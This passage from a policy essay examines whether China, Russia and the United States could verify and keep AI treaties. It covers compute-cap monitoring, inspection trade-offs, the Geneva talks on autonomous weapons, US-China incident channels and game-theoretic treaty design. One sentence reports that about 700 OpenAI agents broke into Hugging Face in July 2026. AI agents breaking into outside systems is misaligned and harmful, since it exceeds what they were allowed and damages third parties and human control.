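Scher and Thiergart assume that a state that cheats would have ample resources, so they doubt some of the cheaper methods. For example, they think inspectors would struggle to identify training by measuring power consumption, because a state could disguise it as other work. They are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a slow link to the rest of the data centre. In large-scale training, the groups must keep exchanging corrections to the model, which are often about as large as the model itself, whereas an answer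 to a user's question is only a few kilobytes. The slow link would therefore block most large training runs and still let the site serve customers.

Inspectors could monitor this arrangement without seeing any code. It is less useful against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because much of that work involves the model producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

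Scher and Thiergart discuss secure processors that sit beside an AI chip and compare its memory with its declared work. They think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits, inspections and interviews fit under oversight. They detect false records and hidden work that staff know about, and they are the closest to being ready, but they let foreigners meet engineers and see buildings. Proof would include re-running declared work, or using mathematics to show that a computation followed the rules. It could reveal the least sensitive information, but it can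 check only declared work. Chip registries, taps and meters fit under infrastructure. They are the best hope of finding undeclared work at a known site, but both governments would have to trust the equipment.

Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with officials and companies. Their paper does not bind either government, but it suggests that researchers on both sides can agree on what needs checking.

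### Whether the tools are ready

Optimists think simple methods would be enough. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, compares hiding a training run from inspectors who work inside laboratories to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison is fairly convincing for data centres that inspectors can enter, but it doesn't apply to ones they don't know about.

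Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They assumed the worst on several points, including that companies could train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims any expertise, found that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. A pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools were ready.

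A data centre shutdown is easier to check than a cap on AI, because a data centre that is shut down draws little power and gives off little heat. But data centres also serve hundreds of millions of customers, so governments would be reluctant to order a shutdown except in an emergency. With better tools for checking caps, states would have to give up much less to join a treaty.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Both governments already require AI developers to report on their own models, at least in part. But *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, says self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

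### What inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the need for inspections can prevent a treaty that both sides want. Each side must see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack or overtake the other. If no amount of inspection can reassure one side without endangering the other, they will not agree. Iraq is one of their cases. Newspapers reported in the late 1990s that American officials had used UN weapons inspections to gather intelligence on the forces protecting Saddam Hussein.

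Model weights make this trade-off especially severe. An inspector can examine a missile without acquiring it, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a laptop, though training them may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

One solution is to let inspectors learn only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run stayed under the cap. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. Purely mathematical proofs still require far too much computation for calculations as large as AI training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a fallback until they improve.

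The cheaper methods rely on hardware, and each government would ask who made it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. If Beijing distrusts an American chip that its companies want to buy, it will be even warier of an American device that reads data entering and leaving its military's computers.

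Engineers are trying to reduce the trust that such checks require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of a data centre's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change, so an operator could not rewrite the record later without being detected. Someone would still have to check the work behind the fingerprints. Harack and colleagues suggest running these checks in a data centre that both governments have examined, where neither would see the other's secrets.

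Trade secrets can make checks harder even when nobody suspects an enemy. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A Chinese ministry would probably not trust an American evaluator in the same way, nor would the Pentagon trust a Chinese one.

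Military computing is even harder to check. An enemy could infer from a military data centre's activity logs that an operation was coming, and could use a list of such sites to choose targets. If a treaty exempted military computing, a government could move a forbidden training run into a military building, but without an exemption, each side's armed forces would have to admit foreign inspectors or monitoring devices to some of their most secret sites.

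New START is a partial precedent because its inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. An AI treaty could let inspectors count the chips at a military site and check that its outside links were too slow for it to join a larger training run. At a site with a few hundred chips, these checks would reveal little about the site's work, and the site could do little harm. But a military site with 100,000 chips could break the cap on its own, and counting the chips would not show whether it had. Neither side could be confident that the other's site complied without learning something about what the site was doing.

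The United States leads in AI and has more to lose if models leak, so an American negotiator would tend to want intrusive inspections in general but narrow ones at American laboratories. China is more secretive and has more to lose if its military sites are exposed, so a Chinese negotiator might accept visits to commercial data centres fairly easily but refuse them at military ones.

### How a compute cap loses its grip

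A cap on training compute would weaken even with better inspection. In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. He added that public estimates of their training compute were usually too high. If outsiders misjudged models they could use every day, foreign intelligence agencies would probably do worse with secret ones.

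On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because they assume that clusters too small to monitor are also too small to be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Both points are fair, and a cap of 10²⁶ might still stop the very largest runs while allowing much frontier work.

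The cost of using AI is also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

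*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the fall in the cost of running AI models on just five benchmarks. Most of the fall came from better models and software. Cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part, because the price of computing fell much more slowly. The result doesn't directly show how quickly a cap on training would lose its effect, because it covers so few benchmarks and doesn't measure the cost of training. A company can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

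Suppose, more cautiously, that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold a year. After three years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow models as capable as those that needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ when governments signed the treaty. Matching a model that needed 10²⁶ at signing would take about 4 × 10²⁴, which 10,000 chips could perform in less than five days. Each year, a violator would need fewer chips to train a model that the treaty had once banned.

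Governments could lower the cap every year, but then they would also have to inspect smaller sites. At some point the cap would apply to universities and ordinary businesses, and there would be too many sites to inspect.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it was better able to understand and monitor its models. Such a limit might last longer than a compute cap because loss reflects better methods as well as more computation. Kaplan likes the idea but points out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, from which models get much of their skill at coding and science. Inspectors would also need to know that they were measuring the company's best model.

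In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how companies divide their chips between tasks. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. They concede that their basic accounting method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but think better auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with 500,000 chips, that is 30,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks.

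*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, suggests also tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends verification to limits on research. These measures come closer to what governments fear, but they rely more on inspecting people's work and less on counting objects. They would also reveal more to a rival, which would learn a lot from seeing which experiments a laboratory was running.

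Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A laboratory needs chips for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run. A limit on a country's total stock of chips should therefore weaken more slowly than a cap on any single training run. It would also be easier to check but, as the disagreement over a freeze suggests, harder to negotiate.

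### When autonomy is a setting

Inspectors have much less to count with autonomous weapons. The American Phalanx gun, which defends warships against incoming missiles, can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval, and it looks the same from the outside either way. Many newer drones can follow a pilot's commands or pick out targets themselves, depending on the software.

Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but an army could install a different version the day after they left. They would also learn from the code how the weapon recognises its targets, which an enemy could use to fool it. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones, so inspectors could examine only a tiny sample.

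Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today, and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests monitoring the compute that armies use for AI, which might be less contentious than monitoring all frontier models. That could work for large military models that help commanders plan, but it would not work for drones, because software that recognises a tank uses only a tiny fraction of the computing that any proposed cap would allow and runs on a small chip inside the aircraft.

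An army can also learn from captured weapons. A drone that keeps chasing a vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link is steering itself. Its owner could still say that a pilot had chosen the target before the link failed, and the owner would hold the records that might settle the matter. Negotiators could instead limit something visible, such as the number or size of armed drones, but this would restrict drones controlled by a person just as much as autonomous ones.

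### How long a cheat would have

Taps and meters could help governments find evidence faster, but they would do less to speed up the argument over whether a mismatch was an error, or a president's decision about what to do. Past arms control disputes lasted for years, so even a government that reacted much faster than usual would probably need a month or more. With that in mind, the table estimates the detection lag for a treaty signed now, when governments would rely on inspectors, informants and satellites, and for one signed after several years' work on monitoring equipment.

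| Breach | Treaty signed now | Treaty with tested equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training run in a declared data centre | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 4 months |
| Secret site with 100,000 chips | 6 months to 2 years | 3 to 12 months |
| Secret groups of about 10,000 chips | 1 to 4 years, or never | 1 to 3 years, or never |
| Banned autonomous mode in a weapon | Until a war, then months or years of argument | Much the same |

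These ranges are rough guesses. In a declared data centre, inspectors without equipment could read the operator's records but not confirm them, so they would depend on someone disclosing a violation. With equipment, random checks might turn up a mismatch within weeks, and most of the delay would come from investigating and responding.

A secret site with 100,000 chips would take a year or more to build, and satellites might well spot it before it opened. Its owner could still dispute whether the treaty covered it. Once open, the site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in twelve days, so a government that waited for proof would probably be too late to stop it.

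Small sites would mostly be discovered through people who know about them. Suppose that 200 people know of a secret project and that each has a 1 percent chance each year of telling a foreign government or a journalist. If they act independently, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will tell within a year. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance, because they are loyal or afraid, that probability falls to 18 percent. A state that can vet its engineers and imprison people who leak could easily be closer to the lower figure. Tracking AI chips would help, but it would miss any that had disappeared before the count began.

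In the earlier calculation with the heavier punishment, a government facing a lag of one year would comply if it put the chance of the AI race ending within a year at 50 percent or less. The limit falls to 29 percent for a lag of two years and 21 percent for three years. A government that put the chance at one in three would therefore keep its declared data centres within the cap if they had working monitors, but it would also have good reason to hide 10,000 chips somewhere else.

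## What these states have been willing to sign on AI

A government that expects to want 10,000 hidden chips can stay out of a treaty banning them, or join the talks and weaken the text until the treaty no longer covers its plans. So far this has been more practical for China, Russia and the United States than signing rules and breaking them, because almost no binding rules on AI exist.

The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 is binding on the states that ratify it, but it does not cover national defence. The United States signed it under Joe Biden, and China and Russia did not. Otherwise the great powers have mostly endorsed declarations. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not limit what anyone may build. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive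 AI that also set no such limits, and the United States refused to sign.

### The words that disappeared in Geneva

Autonomous weapons are the one area of AI where governments have tried for years to write binding rules. The talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. China, Russia and the United States are among its 128 members. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

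The GGE on LAWS, an expert group, has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2017. In 2021 CCW members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022), and in 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW High Contracting Parties, 2025). The group's chair said it adopted those elements on 4 September 2026 (preparatory meeting transcript, United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" but noted record support for negotiating a treaty. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to start negotiations, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

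The review conference that could have started those negotiations opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) tracks the changes to the text.

| When | What the draft would have had states do |
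|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with the key words in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
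| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected that this was a tactic, since a diplomat who claims to have no authority can refuse every offer without defending the refusal.

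According to the legal news site Jurist, the final decision gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. When the drafting ends, the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the members will decide.

The loss of "negotiate" from the Geneva mandate probably matters less than campaigners think. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate requires only "an instrument". Without the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", a text that merely restated existing law would satisfy the Geneva mandate.

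Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the opposing states, which argued that those laws were not written for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

After an earlier round, Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* had already blamed the same two governments for objecting even to references to human control. American policy has changed somewhat between administrations. In December 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, and about a year later it voted against a similar one. Russia opposed both.

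Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. His view is defensible when compared with earlier mandates, because the group has gone from drafting possible measures to drafting elements of an instrument and now the instrument itself. That took five years, during which Russia and Ukraine started building drones by the million. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding text.

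Under the consensus rule, Russia and the United States can each use the same veto again in 2028. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to write them outside the CCW. When CCW members could not agree on a full ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada and other states negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately within about a year, without China, Russia or the United States. The majority probably can't get a treaty on autonomous weapons that both has strong rules and includes the three largest military powers.

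### The weapons China would ban

Løvold and Jurist both name Russia and the United States as the obstacles in Geneva, and neither mentions China. Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It told the expert group that year that it favoured a new protocol. In December 2024 it abstained on the General Assembly resolution that Russia opposed.

China's support costs it little because of the way it defines the weapons. A Chinese position paper of 2018 gave them five characteristics, and a 2022 paper used much the same list for the weapons it called unacceptable:

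- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it could attack the soldiers who launched it and they could not switch it off. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. But a drone that finds tanks by itself after a soldier launches it would escape the ban, because a person took part in the mission, it attacks only tanks and its software does not change in flight. Both papers introduce the list with the words "include but not be limited to", which China could later use to widen or narrow the category.

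The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses a much broader definition, covering weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That would include the tank-hunting drone. Members accepted the wording only provisionally, and a definition alone does not prohibit anything. Still, the claim that China supports a ban is unclear unless it specifies which of the two definitions China means.

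A narrow ban can still be useful. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but still allowed range-finders and other military lasers. A Chinese company had been advertising a laser that could damage eyesight, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined the ban. No army has since made blinding lasers a standard weapon. The ban came before any army depended on them, and a ban on unstoppable, self-teaching weapons might also keep those from spreading while they are still easy to give up. It would not affect the weapons now in use in Ukraine.

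### A channel for incidents

The United States and China have agreed to talk about frontier AI. When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Afterwards Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

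American and Chinese officials had already held a day of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before the Biden administration ended.

Four days after the New York meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was "China's position also", and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [US Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted that public position with the talks.

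The two governments announced the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Their statements, printed together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and said that the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese State Council's statement uses "AI". The name hardly matters, but if the White House misjudged or overstated that agreement, it could do the same with a more important one.

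Neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though the Chinese account was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that a US-China alert channel requires only that both sides admit they share vulnerabilities, not that they already trust each other. This is quite convincing for some emergencies. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If similar agents from a Chinese company had broken into an American bank, Beijing would have had good reason to call Washington and explain that no one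 had ordered an attack. Goldsmith and Posner would call this coordination, since neither side gains by staying silent.

In other emergencies, one side does gain by staying silent. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, hours after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. China has shown displeasure by refusing to talk, and the channels have tended to fail when relations were worst.

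The AI channel is also limited because it connects governments, and companies would usually learn of an incident first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel is well within reach as a confidence-building measure but that "little will change" in the competition itself. Both governments could agree to it easily because it would leave their competition largely unchanged.

### Two accounts of one meeting

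Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules and had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

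China's official account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The word "guardrails" does not appear, and the sentence reports Xi's opinion, not a decision. Elsewhere the account uses "the two sides agreed" about an action plan for stable relations, so its drafters evidently distinguished agreements from remarks.

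The American position was no more settled. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could oppose global rules and still want a bargain with China, but the published accounts do not mention a specific rule that either government accepted.

The most specific claim came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how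 the understanding would work.

Even if Xi did agree, both armies could probably comply without changing anything. A general who orders a thousand drones to attack has taken part in the decision, even if each drone then picks its own target. The word "major" would also exclude most attacks by single drones. Biden and Xi had made a similar promise in Lima in November 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was narrower, but both governments published it in their own accounts, so either could hold the other to the same words.

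Both countries kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left open.

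### Safety on China's terms

Beijing disliked Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development largely because of his terms, which included keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American firms had designed.

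Chinese institutions do take some of the same dangers seriously. In the week after Amodei's essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and AI that improves itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. In July Zeng Yi, a prominent AI scientist in Beijing, had warned the World Peace Forum there that AI might replace humans and drive them extinct. The Chinese news site 观察者网 used his remark as its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

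In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on AI as a threat to human survival. *Qiushi* prints scholars as well as leaders, so not everything in it is policy. But officials read it to learn what the Party wants them to think about, and its editors would be unlikely to publish an article on human extinction if the leadership considered the idea an American trick to hold China back. Trump, by contrast, had called fears of extinction a "hoax" in September.

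A government that fears losing control of its own models has less to gain from cheating, but an article is weak evidence of that fear. Frightened leaders would be restricting their own laboratories or seeking an agreement to restrict everyone's. China regulates its AI companies more than the United States does, but its latest Five-Year Plan also promotes AI throughout the economy. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks neither government is ready for a real loss of control.

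China's main diplomatic proposal on AI is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025 and Xi promoted to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. It would coordinate rules and help poorer countries get and use the technology, and would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

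For many governments this is an attractive offer, and it fits what China already does. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A body for sharing models would ask Chinese companies to do more of what already wins them users abroad. China has not proposed a body that would cap training, which would require those companies to stop at the limit. Hosting the organisation would also give China a large say over its agenda. The United States has been leaving such bodies and is unlikely to join.

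### A peace declaration without arms control

Later on 19 November, Putin joined Trump and Xi for their first three-way meeting. China and Russia then published a "peace declaration", in which the leaders reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. According to AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026), they also promised to advance reform of the United Nations, increase supplies of refined petroleum and uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Trump flew home without commenting.

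The declaration made no commitment on arms control. New START had lapsed nine months earlier, and the three leaders, who together control most of the world's nuclear weapons, could have promised to keep to its limits or resume exchanging data. They agreed that month to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but that commits them only to talk.

The line about nuclear war has a discouraging history. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985, and the leaders of Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France repeated it on 3 January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. The alert didn't break the agreement, because he had agreed only that nuclear war should never happen.

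The clause on immunity is more concrete, but these three states give up little by promising it. The International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, but none of the three is a member, so none had a duty to arrest him anyway. The clause harms smaller countries that rely on the court. Jonathan Eyal of the London think tank RUSI called this pushback against courts the declaration's most interesting aspect: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

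### What easy promises are worth

These promises require so little change in behavior that almost any government that signs them would keep them anyway. The three governments could therefore keep every one for years without revealing how they would behave under a cap on training compute. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing is a government that keeps promises even when they are burdensome. Such a government would answer a hotline as promised 98 percent of the time, and an opportunist would do so 95 percent of the time, because answering is easy for both. If Beijing answers, Washington should raise its estimate from 50 to 51 percent. Ten such promises, all kept, would raise it to 58 percent.

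If the promise is instead a deep one, which the reliable government would keep 90 percent of the time and the opportunist only 30 percent, keeping it once would raise the estimated chance that the government is reliable to 75 percent. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two cases would remain under most reasonable changes to them. Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington.

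Breaking an easy promise is much stronger evidence than keeping one. With the same figures, one unanswered call would cut the estimate from 50 to 29 percent. The incident channel can therefore damage trust more easily than build it, but it may still be worth having because it could prevent an emergency.

Refusals are informative too. An autonomous weapons ban would be among the easiest arms treaties to break secretly, so a government that signs anything and then cheats would have accepted "prohibitions and restrictions" in Geneva and kept building while Western armies held back. Russia spent a night getting the phrase removed. It behaved as though a binding text would harm it, perhaps through embarrassment at home and abroad or pressure from the countries that buy its weapons. Or it may have expected little harm but seen no reason to accept any when it could veto the text without consequence.

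That is only weak evidence against the prediction that such states would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat on it, because the Soviet Union did this with biological weapons and nobody has yet offered China a deep limit on AI that it could sign and then break. American behaviour in Geneva supports a similar reading. The United States argued for voluntary norms, which a president can drop without notice. A government that thought treaties were worthless would have had no need to avoid one.

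All three will face a harder choice in 2028, when the expert group recommends whether its instrument should be binding. By then it will be clearer whether the instrument covers the drones their armies already use or only the weapons in China's list of five.

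## Treaty designs for states that comply only when it pays

The promises China, Russia and the United States have made about AI so far have required them to give up little. A cap on training compute would require them to give up much more, and its drafters would have to assume that each party will keep weighing compliance against cheating for as long as the treaty lasts. The drafters can make cheating less attractive by reducing what a cheater gains, or by making the response faster or harsher.

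A worked example shows how much each of these helps. Suppose the United States and China cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Each earns 3 per quarter by complying and would earn 1.5 in an open race without a treaty. A government that cheats earns 5 per quarter until the other side responds, then 2 rather than 1.5 because it re-enters the race with a lead. As before, complying is worthwhile if the chance that the race is still open when the response arrives is at least (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *p*), which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3.

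A response time of one year is plausible for a declared data centre under a treaty signed now. With that lag, each government complies as long as it puts the chance of the race ending within the year at 33 percent or less. This maximum is the treaty's *tolerance*. A treaty with a high tolerance survives even when its parties think powerful AI is close. The tolerance is only 13 percent for a hidden group of 10,000 chips that takes three years to find. The payoffs are invented, so the differences between designs matter more than the exact figures.

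### Lowering the gain from cheating

Drafters can start with a shallow cap, which gives states less reason to cheat, and deepen it later. A first cap that is half as strict might bring half the benefit, a quarter of the extra gain from undetected cheating, and half the lead for a cheater that gets caught. The payoffs for complying, cheating undetected and getting caught would then be 2.25, 2.75 and 1.75, and the tolerance for undetected cheating would rise from 33 to 50 percent. The 1991 START treaty spread its cuts over three phases in seven years, so neither side had to disarm far ahead of the other.

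Tightening a treaty's caps in stages mostly postpones the compliance problem. A government can comply through the easy stages, study how the inspectors work, and cheat or leave when the hard stage arrives. Stages make most sense if the parties lower each cap only after monitoring equipment has improved enough to check compliance with it.

They can also make compliance worth more by sharing benefits, such as chips or access to advanced models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does this by promising peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Suppose such benefits add 0.5 to China's payoff each quarter. China would also collect them while cheating undetected, so undetected cheating would be worth 5.5. If China would lose the benefits on detection, they raise the tolerance to 43 percent. If it could keep them, as it could keep chips already delivered, the tolerance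 would stay at 33 percent.

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and India promised to use it for peaceful purposes. India took plutonium from that reactor for the nuclear device it tested in 1974. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the reactor, which ran until 2010.

A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) argues that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Indian case supports that caution. Access to an American model over the internet would be a safer offer, because the company running it could cut it off in minutes, but China would value it less for the same reason.

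Another design is to forbid only what every party fears. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 5 percent chance per quarter of losing control of its own forbidden model valued cheating at 4 instead of 5. With the payoffs used here, that raises the tolerance to 50 percent. Fear of radioactive fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space. That treaty also shows the limits of this design, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

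The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing as having little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Scott Singer is less pessimistic. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he suggests that China's rejection of a slowdown reflects geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the best time to propose a narrow limit might be shortly after a frightening incident. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments begin by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns, which would at least give them a text to work from after such an incident.

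### Shortening the lag

If tested monitoring equipment and permanent inspectors cut the response time for a declared data centre from a year to three months, the tolerance would rise from 33 to 80 percent. Even a cut to six months would raise it to 56 percent.

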